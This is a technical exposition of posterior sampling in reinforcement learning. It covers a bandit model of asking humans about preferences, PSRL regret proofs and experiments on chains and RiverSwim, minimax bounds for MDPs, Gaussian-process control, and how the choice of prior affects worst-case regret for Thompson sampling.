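Jeon and Van Roy compared IDS with two "explore then exploit" agents on ten random instances with 16 arms. To gather as much information as possible, these agents try all 32 actions equally often for a fixed number of rounds, then pull whichever arm looks best. One agent explored for 3,200 rounds (100 tries of each action) and the other for 16,000 rounds (500 tries of each).

The regret of IDS was close to $16\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, or about 2,000 after 16,000 rounds. The exploring agents had far higher regret. Half of their exploratory actions are questions, so exploration has an average regret of about 1.05 per round, or about 16,900 over the longer phase. Exploration also did not reliably identify the best arm. After 500 tries, an estimated rate is typically off by about 0.02, which is enough to confuse two arms of similar value. An agent that has stopped exploring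 never corrects this mistake, so its regret grows slowly in proportion to $T$. Thompson sampling was not in the simulation, but at 0.30 per round, its regret would have been about 4,900 over 16,000 rounds, less than that of the longer exploration phase but more than twice that of IDS.

Asking on a fixed schedule does not help either. An agent that asks at least once in every 100 rounds loses an average of at least 0.01 per round forever. To keep regret low, the agent must ask less often as its uncertainty shrinks. Jeon and Van Roy use this point to criticise how developers train language models, with human judgements collected in a separate phase before deployment. Ten runs of a 16-arm bandit are weak evidence for that comparison, since developers can resume collecting judgements after deployment.

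### How much of alignment the toy problem models

The problem models an agent that is unsure both of what its actions cause and of what the human wants, and that must give something up to get answers. The reward is also separate from anything the agent can observe. These features are enough to make Thompson sampling fail, and none of them depends on the particular reward function.

Jeon and Van Roy describe the best arm as the one whose outcomes and human preferences are most aligned, but the reward function $r(a)$ does not measure how closely the two match. An arm with $\phi_a = \theta_a = 0.5$ matches perfectly and has a reward of 0.5, while one with $\phi_a = 1$ and $\theta_a = 0.6$ matches less well and has a reward of 0.6. They make no claim for this function outside the example.

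Several simplifications make asking look easier than it is. Every question carries the same penalty, the agent knows the distribution of errors in the human's answers, and its actions cannot influence those answers. Other simplifications make asking look harder. Preferences about different arms are independent, so the agent must ask about each of the 16 arms separately, whereas real preferences are related in ways that would let one answer inform many decisions. Preferences also never change. If they did, the agent would have reason to keep asking indefinitely, and the argument against fixed schedules would fail.

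The human's preferences also reduce to a single number for each arm. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) shows that when goals conflict, what the agent has to learn depends on how regret is counted. An arm is dominated if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If every pull of a dominated arm counts as a loss of 1, the natural target is the set of undominated arms. If the loss is the size of the shortfall, the agent may need more detailed information about the rewards than that set provides. For the first kind of loss, the paper's version of Thompson sampling also explores at random, with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, so that it keeps sampling arms that its posterior draws would not select.

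Every mistake in the bandit alignment problem adds at most 2 to the regret and leaves the next round unchanged. The agent can ask the human about their preferences, but it cannot let the human choose the action.

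## An unknown Markov decision process: sampling a whole model

In an MDP, an agent may have to take many unrewarded steps before it reaches the state it needs to learn about. PSRL can complete such a sequence because it follows one sampled model for a whole episode. As before, there are $S$ states and each episode lasts $H$ steps, but $A$ is now the number of actions and $K$ the number of episodes, so there are $T = KH$ steps in total.

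### One sample per episode

PSRL starts from a prior over MDPs and repeats four steps in each episode $k$:

1. Draw an MDP $M_k$ from the posterior, given the full record of earlier episodes.
2. Compute the policy $\pi_k$ that is optimal for $M_k$. Backward induction does this exactly. It finds the best action in every state for the last step of the episode, then for the step before that, and so on back to the first.
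3. Follow $\pi_k$ for all $H$ steps and record each reward and next state.
4. Update the posterior with the new data.

A common prior gives each state–action pair its own Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For each pair, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state and adds one whenever it sees that transition. With three states and initial counts of $(1,1,1)$, three moves to state 2 change the counts to $(1,4,1)$ and raise the expected probability of state 2 from a third to two thirds. To sample a model, the agent draws once from each pair's Dirichlet distribution and once for each unknown reward. Planning takes about $S^2AH$ multiplications, or 20,000 for 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps.

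A corridor example shows why it matters to keep one sample for the whole episode. An agent stands at one end of a corridor that takes $H$ steps to cross. It knows the layout, gives probability $\tfrac12$ to a large reward at the far end, and can collect a small, certain reward by turning back. It learns whether the large reward is there only if it goes forward at every step. With one sample per episode, it crosses the corridor with probability $\tfrac12$. Nothing it sees on the way changes its beliefs, so if it drew a new sample at every step, it would cross only if all $H$ samples included the large reward. The probability of that is $2^{-H}$, which is about one in a thousand for $H = 10$ and one in a billion for $H = 30$.

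Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, tested PSRL on chains of this kind, where the agent did not know the layout either. Episodes on a chain of $N$ states last $N$ steps, and only the policy of moving right at every step has a positive expected reward. Exploration without a sustained plan needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes, which exceeds ten million once $N$ reaches 24. Osband and Van Roy ran PSRL on chains of 2 to 100 states, with ten random seeds each and up to ten million episodes, and it learned the optimal policy in every run.

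Episode length also matters when the environment does not fix it. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, point out that an agent may never learn a policy whose rewards take longer to arrive if its episodes are too short, and that it wastes data if they are too long because it goes without updating its policy. In environments that never reset, some mistakes may also be permanent.

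### RiverSwim

RiverSwim is a standard test with six states in a row. The agent starts at the far left and chooses to swim left or right at each step. Swimming left, with the current, always works, and the leftmost state gives a small reward. Swimming right often fails, but the optimal policy is to keep swimming right because the reward at the right end is much larger. An agent that explores carelessly finds the small reward first and has little reason to leave it.

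Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar regret bound. UCRL2 keeps a set of statistically plausible MDPs and follows the policy with the highest value that any MDP in the set allows. The comparison also included randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. Each figure is total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 simulations:

| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 | UCRL2 / PSRL |
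|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 68.8 | 1,260 | 18 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |
| Random MDPs, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15 |

In the runs without resets, PSRL used UCRL2's rule of starting a new episode when the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled. Regret on the random MDPs can exceed one per step because the prior did not restrict rewards to between 0 and 1.

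The random MDPs were drawn from PSRL's own prior, which gave it an advantage. RiverSwim was not drawn from that prior, and PSRL's lead was larger there. Part of the gap exists because UCRL2's plausible set is crude. A later optimistic algorithm with a better-shaped set improved on UCRL2, but according to Osband and colleagues, its regret on RiverSwim was still orders of magnitude higher than PSRL's.

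### From an unknown optimum to one-step errors

The proof that Osband and colleagues gave for PSRL has three parts. The first removes the unknown optimal policy. Let $M$ be the true MDP and $\Delta_k$ the regret in episode $k$. As in a bandit, the posterior-sampling identity lets the optimal value in the sampled model, $V^{M_k}_{\pi_k}(s_1)$, stand in for the unknown optimal value in $M$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid \text{history}] = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{M_k}_{\pi_k}(s_1) - V^M_{\pi_k}(s_1) \,\big|\, \text{history}\big].$$

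Both terms now evaluate the policy that the agent follows, once in the sampled model and once in the true environment.

The second part breaks this gap into errors at single steps. Let $V^k_h$ and $V_h$ be the values of $\pi_k$ from step $h$ onwards in the sampled and true MDPs, and let $PV$ be the average of $V$ over the next state. The Bellman recursion states that the value of a policy at one step is the immediate reward plus the average value at the next step. Writing it out for both MDPs and subtracting gives

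$$V^k_h - V_h = (r_{M_k} - r_M) + (P_{M_k} - P_M)V^k_{h+1} + P_M\big(V^k_{h+1} - V_{h+1}\big).$$

The last term is the same gap one step later, averaged over the true transitions, so the agent's actual path determines where it falls. Repeating the substitution until the episode ends leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid \text{history}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big\{(r_{M_k} - r_M) + (P_{M_k} - P_M)V^k_{h+1}\Big\}(s_h,a_h)\,\Big|\,\text{history}\right].$$

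The sum includes only the states and actions that the agent encounters. The sampled model may be badly wrong elsewhere without adding to the regret. Wherever it is wrong along the agent's path, the agent collects data that will correct it.

The third part bounds the one-step errors. Let $N$ be the number of earlier visits to a pair $(s,a)$. The confidence set contains every MDP whose next-state probabilities and mean rewards for that pair lie within

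$$\beta(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\,\ln(2SAKt)}{\max(1,N)}}$$

of the observed frequencies and averages, where $t$ is the current step and the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences. The true MDP falls outside the set with probability at most $1/K$. The set depends only on the history, so the sampled MDP falls outside it with the same probability. A failure costs at most $H$, and the failures of both models over $K$ episodes therefore cost at most $2H$ in expectation.

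When both models are inside the set, the error at a step is of order $H\beta$, because values lie between 0 and $H$. Over $n$ visits to one state-action pair, the $1/\sqrt{N}$ factors in $\beta$ sum to about $2\sqrt{n}$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the total over all $SA$ pairs is at most about $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $H$ and by the $\sqrt{S}$ in $\beta$ gives regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

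This argument uses the prior only in the identity, so the bound holds for any prior. The bound is also very loose. With the constants that Osband and colleagues give, it is about 318,000 for the RiverSwim experiment, where regret over 10,000 steps cannot exceed 10,000. PSRL's measured regret was 68.8. RiverSwim is one environment and the bound is an average over a prior, but a difference this large comes mostly from looseness in the analysis.

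### The same proof with optimism

For an optimistic algorithm, the first part of the proof uses an inequality instead of an equality. If the true MDP is in the confidence set, the highest value in the set is at least the true optimal value. Regret is then at most the optimistic value minus the policy's value in the true MDP, and the rest of the proof is the same. Osband and Van Roy (2017) showed more generally that whenever an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound with a proof of this form, PSRL has a Bayesian regret bound at most twice as large, plus 2. The factor of two arises because both the sampled value and the true value can differ from the optimistic one.

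PSRL uses the confidence set only in its proof and never computes it, whereas UCRL2 uses the set to choose actions, so every loose constant leads to extra exploration. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10,000 episodes of ten steps, the width $\beta$ halfway through the run is above 2 for any state-action pair with fewer than about 1,800 visits, and the average pair has had only 500. No two distributions can be more than 2 apart, so for these pairs the set still includes every possible distribution over next states.

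The shape of the set causes a second loss. Osband and Van Roy use a two-step example with no decisions, in which every episode moves from a starting state to one of 100 others at random and gives that state's reward, 0 or 1. Suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards, and has seen 1,000 episodes. It has visited each state about ten times, so with noise of standard deviation 1, its estimate for each state is off by about 0.3. In a posterior sample these errors are independent and mostly cancel, so the sampled value of an episode is off by only about 0.03. UCRL2 builds a separate interval for each state and uses the upper end of every interval at once, so its value is too high by 0.3 or more, an error larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. Being optimistic at every step of a long episode inflates the value in the same way, with $H$ in place of $S$.

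A better-shaped set would avoid this, but Osband and Van Roy argued that any optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as PSRL would probably be computationally intractable. They had a proof only in a restricted setting. In linear bandits, for instance, finding the most optimistic hypothesis in an ellipsoidal set can be NP-hard. Their prediction has not held up well for MDPs with finitely many states. UCBVI, which Azar, Osband and Munos published in the same year, adds a bonus for uncertainty at each step of a backward recursion and attains the minimax rate.

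That result did not settle how good PSRL is, so PSRL needed its own proof. The factor-of-two theorem applies to algorithms that pick one optimistic MDP from a set, but UCBVI's optimistic values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP, as Goo and Hong (2026) explain in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*.

### The sequence of bounds

The minimax regret rate depends on whether the transition probabilities and rewards can change between steps of an episode. In a time-homogeneous MDP they are the same at every step, and the rate is $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, up to logarithms. In a time-inhomogeneous MDP they may change, so the agent has $H$ separate tables to learn and the rate rises to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the agent has 100 next-state distributions to learn in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

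In terms of episodes, the 2013 bound is $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$, which exceeds the homogeneous minimax rate by a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$. The $\sqrt{S}$ comes from bounding the errors in all next-state probabilities at once. With 20 possible next states and 500 visits, the total error of the observed frequencies is of order $\sqrt{20/500} = 0.2$. If each next state is assigned a fixed value between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated average value is about $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$, however many next states there are.

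Osband and Van Roy (2017) exploited this for priors that give each state–action pair an independent Dirichlet distribution. They showed that if the counts for a pair sum to $n \ge 2$, the sampled average of a fixed list of values is no more spread out than a normal variable with variance $1/n$. This removed the factor of $\sqrt{S}$. They conjectured that a further factor of $\sqrt{H}$ could be removed. Their analysis allows an error of order $H$ at every step, but an agent that already expects almost no further reward in an episode cannot lose much more in it.

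The chain experiment supported the conjecture. When $S = H = N$, the three rates $HS\sqrt{AT}$, $H\sqrt{SAT}$ and $\sqrt{HSAT}$ imply learning times that grow as $N^5$, $N^4$ and $N^3$. Osband and Van Roy measured growth close to $N^5$ for UCRL2 and $N^3$ for PSRL. At $N = 50$, $N^5$ is 2,500 times as large as $N^3$.

In 2023, Moradipari and colleagues took an information-theoretic route, described below, to a bound for inhomogeneous MDPs. Goo and Hong set out the sequence as follows, omitting logarithms:

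| Work | Time setting | Prior | Bayesian regret | Excess over the minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | Homogeneous | Any | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | Homogeneous | Independent Dirichlet transitions, independent rewards | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Moradipari and colleagues, 2023 | Inhomogeneous | Independent steps and components, with conditions on the posterior and on visits | $\lambda H\sqrt{SAK} + T_0$ | Up to $\sqrt{H}$, plus $T_0$ |
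| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Inhomogeneous | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^2$ | None in the leading term |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Homogeneous | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^2K} + SAH(S+H)$ | None in the leading term |

Here $\lambda$ and the constant $T_0$ depend on the prior, and $\lambda$ is at most $H+1$. The expression $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ appears twice, but is optimal only in the inhomogeneous setting.

### The empirical reference

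Goo and Hong prove in a September 2026 preprint that unmodified PSRL attains the minimax rate for every prior. The prior may link any part of the MDP to any other, so that a transition in one state changes the agent's beliefs about rewards in another. Modified versions already had worst-case guarantees at this rate, but whether the original algorithm attains it had been an open question.

The transition error $(P_{M_k} - P_M)V_k$ is the difficult term. Here $V_k$ is the sampled model's optimal value at the next step. Saving a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ requires a fixed list of values, but $V_k$ comes from the same draw as $P_{M_k}$. If the sample overstates the chance of reaching some state, it may also overstate that state's value.

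Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies $\hat p$ between the two models. With $V_*$ for the true optimal value at the next step,

$$(P_{M_k} - P_M)V_k = (P_{M_k} - \hat p)V_k + (\hat p - P_M)V_* + (\hat p - P_M)(V_k - V_*).$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the identity. The first two terms pair each model's transitions with that model's own values. For any fixed MDP these values are a fixed list, so the average value of the observed next states must be close to the average that the MDP predicts. Goo and Hong turn this into a test that any candidate MDP passes or fails on the data. The true MDP passes with high probability. Since the test depends only on the history and the candidate, the sampled MDP passes with the same probability. The argument does not require independence, and neither term has an extra factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

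The third term still requires control over every next state at once, with the factor of $\sqrt{S}$. It is manageable because $V_k - V_*$ shrinks as the sample approaches the truth. To make this precise, Goo and Hong replace the crude range $H$ with a variance. Each error is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/N}$, where the variance is that of the relevant values over the true next state. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum over all steps of all episodes is at most

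$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum \mathrm{Var}}\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum 1/N}.$$

There are $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action, and each contributes about $\ln K$ to the second sum. The first sum would reach $H^3K$ if the variance could be $H^2$ at every step. But an identity based on the Bellman recursion limits the total variance of $V_*$ over a whole episode to about $2H^2$, plus a term proportional to regret. The leading part of the sum is therefore of order $H^2K$, and the product is

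$$\sqrt{H^2K}\cdot\sqrt{HSA} = \sqrt{SAH^3K}.$$

For the difference $V_k - V_*$, the same identity bounds the total variance by $2H$ times the sum of the one-step errors and the regret in that episode. This bound has no separate $H^2$ term, so the variance is small when the errors are small. Treating the two values separately would leave an $H^2$ term in every episode, and the factor of $\sqrt{S}$ would then multiply the leading term.

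The regret $x$ now appears on both sides of an inequality of the form $x \le a + \sqrt{bx}$, with $a$ of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ and $b$ of order $S^2AH^2$. Since $\sqrt{bx}$ is at most $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 b$, we get $x \le 2a + b$. The extra factor of $\sqrt{S}$ affects only the additive term $b$, which grows with $K$ only through logarithmic factors.

No algorithm can have a better rate for every prior, because the worst-case lower bound uses a randomly chosen hard MDP, and the distribution it is drawn from can serve as the prior. For easier priors, PSRL may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

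Goo and Hong also cover MDPs with too many states to tabulate, provided $d$ unknown parameters at each step determine all the transition probabilities linearly and the agent knows the rewards. Regret is then of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, again for any prior and at the minimax rate. Li and Luo had earlier proved a bound that was larger by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, and they assumed that the parameters at different steps were independent.

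### When the rate takes over

The additive term is large in problems of modest size. Take $S = 20$, $A = 5$ and $H = 10$, and leave out constants and logarithms:

| Episodes $K$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $S^2AH^2$ | Trivial limit $HK$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31,600 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 316,000 | 200,000 | 10,000,000 |

At 10,000 episodes, the additive term alone is twice the most the agent could lose. At a million episodes, the two terms together are about 5% of that limit.

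At a million episodes, however, the logarithms multiply the leading term by at least 24 and the additive term by at least 590. Even with every unspecified constant set to 1, the bound drops below $HK$ only after about 20 million episodes. The theorem establishes how PSRL's regret grows in the long run, but the evidence for its performance in shorter runs still comes from simulations.

### Information ratios in an MDP

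The information-ratio method carries over to MDPs by treating a whole episode as one round. Let $Z$ be a learning target, such as the optimal policy, and suppose that the squared expected regret in an episode is always at most $\Gamma$ times the information that the episode gives about $Z$. The same steps as for bandits yield

$$\mathrm{BR}_K \le \sqrt{\Gamma\;\mathrm{Ent}(Z)\;K}.$$

The hard part is finding a target for which both factors are small. In 2022, Hao and Lattimore claimed a bound for PSRL based on a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the true environment. Goo and Hong report that Moradipari and colleagues found the proof behind this construction incorrect and supplied a corrected version. Goo and Hong therefore leave Hao and Lattimore's claimed rate out of their comparison.

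The repaired analysis requires a prior that is independent across the steps of an episode, a posterior that converges on the truth, and an agent that keeps a positive probability of visiting the relevant states. Even then, the bound on the ratio applies only to sufficiently late episodes. The constant $T_0$ accounts for the earlier ones and can be large for some priors.

Goo and Hong identify a further obstacle to reaching the minimax rate for all priors this way. Different priors may produce the largest possible ratio and the largest possible entropy, which a natural approach would multiply together. In their example, each episode starts by moving to one of $A$ intermediate states at random. In each of these states, one action leads to a reward of 1 and the others lead to no reward. The learning target is the full list of best actions.

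Under one prior, the same action is best in every intermediate state, and each of the $A$ actions is equally likely to be that one. There is little to learn, but learning it is expensive, since each failure eliminates only one candidate. Under the other prior, the best action in each state is either action 1 or action 2, chosen independently. There is much more to learn, but a single visit settles the matter for a state. With $A = 100$ the figures are:

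| | Largest ratio | Entropy (nats) | Product | Regret bound at $K = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared best action | 17.5 | 4.6 | 81 | 898 |
| Separate best actions | 0.36 | 69.3 | 25 | 500 |
| Larger of each | 17.5 | 69.3 | 1,213 | 3,483 |

Neither prior justifies the last row. In general, combining the maxima inflates the regret bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{S/\ln S}$, which is enough to prevent a minimax result. The method remains valid for any single prior, and its bound still improves when the agent has good prior knowledge, unlike Goo and Hong's bound, which depends only on the size of the problem.

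### Sampling and planning in practice

All these theorems assume that the agent samples from the exact posterior and plans perfectly for the MDP it draws. Both are easy with independent Dirichlet priors. Correlated priors are harder because the posterior may have no closed form. Goo and Hong's theorem covers these priors but gives no method for sampling from their posteriors.

Osband and colleagues mention the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm as one option. It moves from one hypothesis to another by a random walk, accepting or rejecting each move so that in the long run it visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. A walk that stops early draws from a somewhat different distribution. If the probability of some set of MDPs is off by as much as $\varepsilon$, the first part of the regret proof can be off by $H\varepsilon$ in every episode. With $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon =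 0.01$, that is up to 100,000 over a million episodes, about a third of the leading term in the example above. Unless the sampling error shrinks over time, the bound on this added error grows in proportion to $K$. Goo and Hong leave approximate sampling and planning to future work.

Osband and Van Roy (2017) also define Gaussian PSRL, an approximation that requires less computation and does not sample a model. It works backwards through the episode with the average model and adds independent normal noise to the estimated value of every action. The noise has a standard deviation of about $(H+1)/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. The proof of their $H\sqrt{SAT}$ bound for PSRL also applies to this version, but on the chains its learning time grew close to $N^4$, compared with $N^3$ for PSRL. Sampling a whole model therefore gave an advantage that the bound did not capture.

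In continuous control, such as steering a robot arm, states and actions are lists of real numbers, so the transitions can't be listed in a table. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose next state is $f(s,a)$ plus normal noise, where $f$ is unknown and the reward function is known. The prior over $f$ is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The agent draws a function from the posterior, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy for an episode.

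Flynn and colleagues prove that Bayesian regret is of order $H\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, up to logarithms, where $\gamma_T$ is the information that the observations are expected to give about $f$. The bound is useful only if $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. That is not automatic, because the noise can push the system into states arbitrarily far from any it has visited before. For the usual priors, the most that $T$ observations can reveal when they may lie anywhere is

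$$\frac{T}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is proportional to $T$ and would make the regret bound proportional to $T$ as well. Flynn and colleagues solve the problem by showing that, with high probability, the visited states stay within a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with $T$. Earlier bounds for Gaussian-process priors either grew faster with the information gain or required the prior to favour very smooth functions. A 2019 bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan grew exponentially with the information gain over an episode.

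The computation is much heavier than in a finite MDP. Computing the exact posterior involves inverting a matrix with one row for every observed transition. After 1,000 episodes of ten steps, the matrix has 9,000 rows, and standard inversion time grows with the cube of the number of rows. Planning is also harder, because backward induction over a table can't be used for a general function $f$. Flynn and colleagues assume an oracle that returns an optimal policy for any function the agent draws, but a working controller has to use an approximate planner.

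## One fixed environment: from average to worst-case guarantees

Nearly all the bounds so far apply to regret averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior. The agent faces only one of those environments, and its regret there can be far above the average.

### What an average implies about one case

A worst-case bound is also a Bayesian bound for every prior, but going the other way costs a factor. Let $B$ be an algorithm's Bayesian regret and $p$ the prior probability of the true environment $\theta$. Bayesian regret is a weighted sum of regrets, none of them negative, so the single term $p\,\mathrm{Reg}_T(\theta)$ is at most $B$. Hence

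$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\theta) \le \frac{B}{p}.$$

With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, $p = 1/N$ and the factor is $N$.

If 1,000 hypotheses about ten arms are equally likely, and each arm is best under 100 of them, the information-ratio bound on Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is 339. Dividing by each hypothesis's prior probability, $p = 0.001$, gives 339,000, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000. The converted bound drops below one unit per round only after about 11.5 million rounds, and is about 0.11 per round after a billion. It still grows as $\sqrt T$ because $p$ does not depend on $T$, but its constant is a thousand times larger.

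No factor smaller than $1/p$ is possible without knowing more about the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm has no regret under 999 of the hypotheses and loses one unit per round under the last. Over 10,000 rounds, its Bayesian regret is 10 and its regret under the last hypothesis is 10,000, which is exactly $B/p$.

With a continuous prior, each environment has probability zero, so the conversion fails. The weaker guarantee that still holds is that environments with regret above $B/\delta$ have total prior probability of at most $\delta$. If $B = 339$, regret exceeds 6,780 in at most 5% of environments, weighted by the prior, but the agent cannot tell from the bound whether it is in one of them.

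*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) works out the dependence on $p$ for Thompson sampling in the smallest interesting case, with two arms and two hypotheses. Arm 1 succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ under the true hypothesis and $\tfrac12 - \Delta$ under the false one. Arm 2 succeeds half the time under both, so only pulls of arm 1 are informative. Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 with the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. If that probability starts at 0.001, the agent needs a thousand rounds on average to get its first useful observation.

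Liu and Li proved that regret under the true hypothesis is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small and $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when $p$ is close to 1, with matching lower bounds. The upper bounds assume that no single observation can change the odds between the hypotheses by more than a fixed factor. At a million rounds, $\sqrt{T/p}$ is about 31,600 for $p = 0.001$ and $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ is about 32 for $p = 0.999$. The constants are loose. For the hard case with $p = 0.001$, the lower bound on regret is only 133, while the agent could lose at most about 11,200.

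Converting the entropy bound would have given 89,000, which is larger than $\sqrt{T/p}$ by a factor of less than three. Dividing by $p$ loosens the bound less here than in the thousand-hypothesis example because a lopsided prior also has low entropy, which makes $B$ small.

The proof uses the fact that, when data come from the true environment, Bayes' rule keeps the expected value of $1/p_t$ constant, where $p_t$ is the posterior probability of the truth. Each observation multiplies $1/p_t$ by the probability the agent gave to that observation, divided by its true probability. This factor averages to 1 under the true distribution, so the probability that $p_t$ ever falls to a fraction $c$ of its starting value is at most $c$. For example, a prior of 0.001 drops to 0.0001 in at most one run in ten. Because the posterior probability of the truth rarely falls far below its prior, most of the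 harm comes from a low prior and slow learning.

This example is harsher than most applications because its hypotheses have no structure. A uniform prior over click rates gives every exact list of rates probability zero, yet Thompson sampling does well with it, because neighbouring lists have the same best arm and gain weight from the same data.

### Direct proofs for independent arms

Agrawal and Goyal, and separately Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, analyzed Thompson sampling in a fixed Bernoulli bandit around 2012. They treated the uniform prior as part of the algorithm and did not assume that the true click rates were drawn from it. The posterior-sampling identity does not apply in this setting, because the true click rates are fixed while the sampled ones are random. The proof must instead show that the agent does not underrate the best arm for long.

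Suppose the agent has pulled the best arm $n$ times, and let $q_n$ be the posterior probability that its next draw for that arm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean or above it. Until the agent pulls the arm again, $q_n$ stays the same. The expected number of rounds with draws that are too low is therefore at most $(1-q_n)/q_n$. Adding up over $n$, the expected number of rounds in which the agent overlooks the best arm through low draws is at most

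$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-q_n}{q_n}\right].$$

If this sum stays finite as $T$ grows, the remaining regret comes from pulls that the agent needs to rule out the other arms. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that any reasonable algorithm needs a number of such pulls that grows as $\ln T$. For Bernoulli arms, with $D(\theta_a \| \theta^*)$ the divergence between the success rates of arm $a$ and the best arm, the smallest possible regret is asymptotically

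$$\sum_{a:\,\theta_a < \theta^*} \frac{\theta^* - \theta_a}{D(\theta_a \,\|\, \theta^*)}\,\ln T.$$

For the three arms with success rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the sum is 3.55, so each tenfold increase in the horizon adds about 8.2 to the regret. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling with a uniform prior attains this constant.

Regret can grow logarithmically in each environment and still have a worst case of order $\sqrt T$, because the constant multiplying $\log T$ depends on the gap between arms. For two arms with success rates near one half and a gap of $\Delta$, the constant is about $1/(2\Delta)$, which grows as the gap shrinks, but regret also cannot exceed $\Delta T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the logarithmic term and $\Delta T$ are equal at a gap of about 0.02, where each is about 215. Agrawal and Goyal proved worst-case bounds that match the minimax rate up to logarithmic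 factors, and in 2020 Jin and colleagues removed those factors with a modified version of posterior sampling.

### Priors that ruin the guarantee

The choice of prior hardly matters for Bernoulli arms in the long run, since the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior (a standard "non-informative" choice) both attain the best constant. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, found that this changes when rewards are normally distributed and the agent knows neither the mean nor the variance. They studied priors with density proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-1-\alpha}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an arm's rewards:

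| Prior | $\alpha$ | Regret of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the variance | $-1$ | Best possible logarithmic rate |
| Uniform over the standard deviation | $-1/2$ | Best possible logarithmic rate |
| Reference | $0$ | Misses the best constant |
| Jeffreys | $1/2$ | Grows as a power of $T$ |

None of these densities has a finite integral, so none is a probability distribution, and no Bayesian regret bound applies.

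The failure starts with a few unlucky rewards that lie close together. Suppose arm 2 has a known mean of 0 and arm 1 has a true mean of 1. Under the Jeffreys prior, the agent can begin sampling after two pulls of arm 1. If those pulls return $-0.50$ and $-0.51$, the agent infers that arm 1 has a low mean and a tiny variance. The chance that the next mean it samples for arm 1 is above 0 is about 1 in 41,000, and every round until a sampled mean exceeds 0 has a regret of 1.

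Such coincidences are rare, but they can still make the average wait infinite. Let $S$ be the sum of squared deviations of the first $n$ rewards from their average. When that average is too low and $S$ is small, the expected wait for a good draw grows as $S^{-(n-1)/2-\alpha}$, while the probability density of $S$ near zero is proportional to $S^{(n-3)/2}$. Their product is proportional to $S^{-1-\alpha}$, and its integral near zero is finite only if $\alpha$ is negative. Honda and Takemura's results also divide between negative and nonnegative $\alpha$. For the Jeffreys prior and two initial pulls, capping the wait at the horizon $T$ gives an average of order $\sqrt T$.

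Honda and Takemura note that Thompson sampling with these priors performs well except in rare bad runs. The priors may be reasonable for someone who cares about typical runs, but they are unsuitable for someone who cares about expected regret in every environment. This risk isn't apparent from the label "non-informative".

### Linear bandits and the price of inflation

In a linear bandit with $d$ features, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The worst-case bounds of Agrawal and Goyal, and of Abeille and Lazaric, are of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ and apply only to a modified algorithm that multiplies the spread of the posterior by about $\sqrt d$. For years it was unclear whether the modification was necessary or just made the proof easier. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret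 of Linear Thompson Sampling*, showed that the unmodified algorithm can have regret proportional to $T$ for a number of rounds exponential in $d$.

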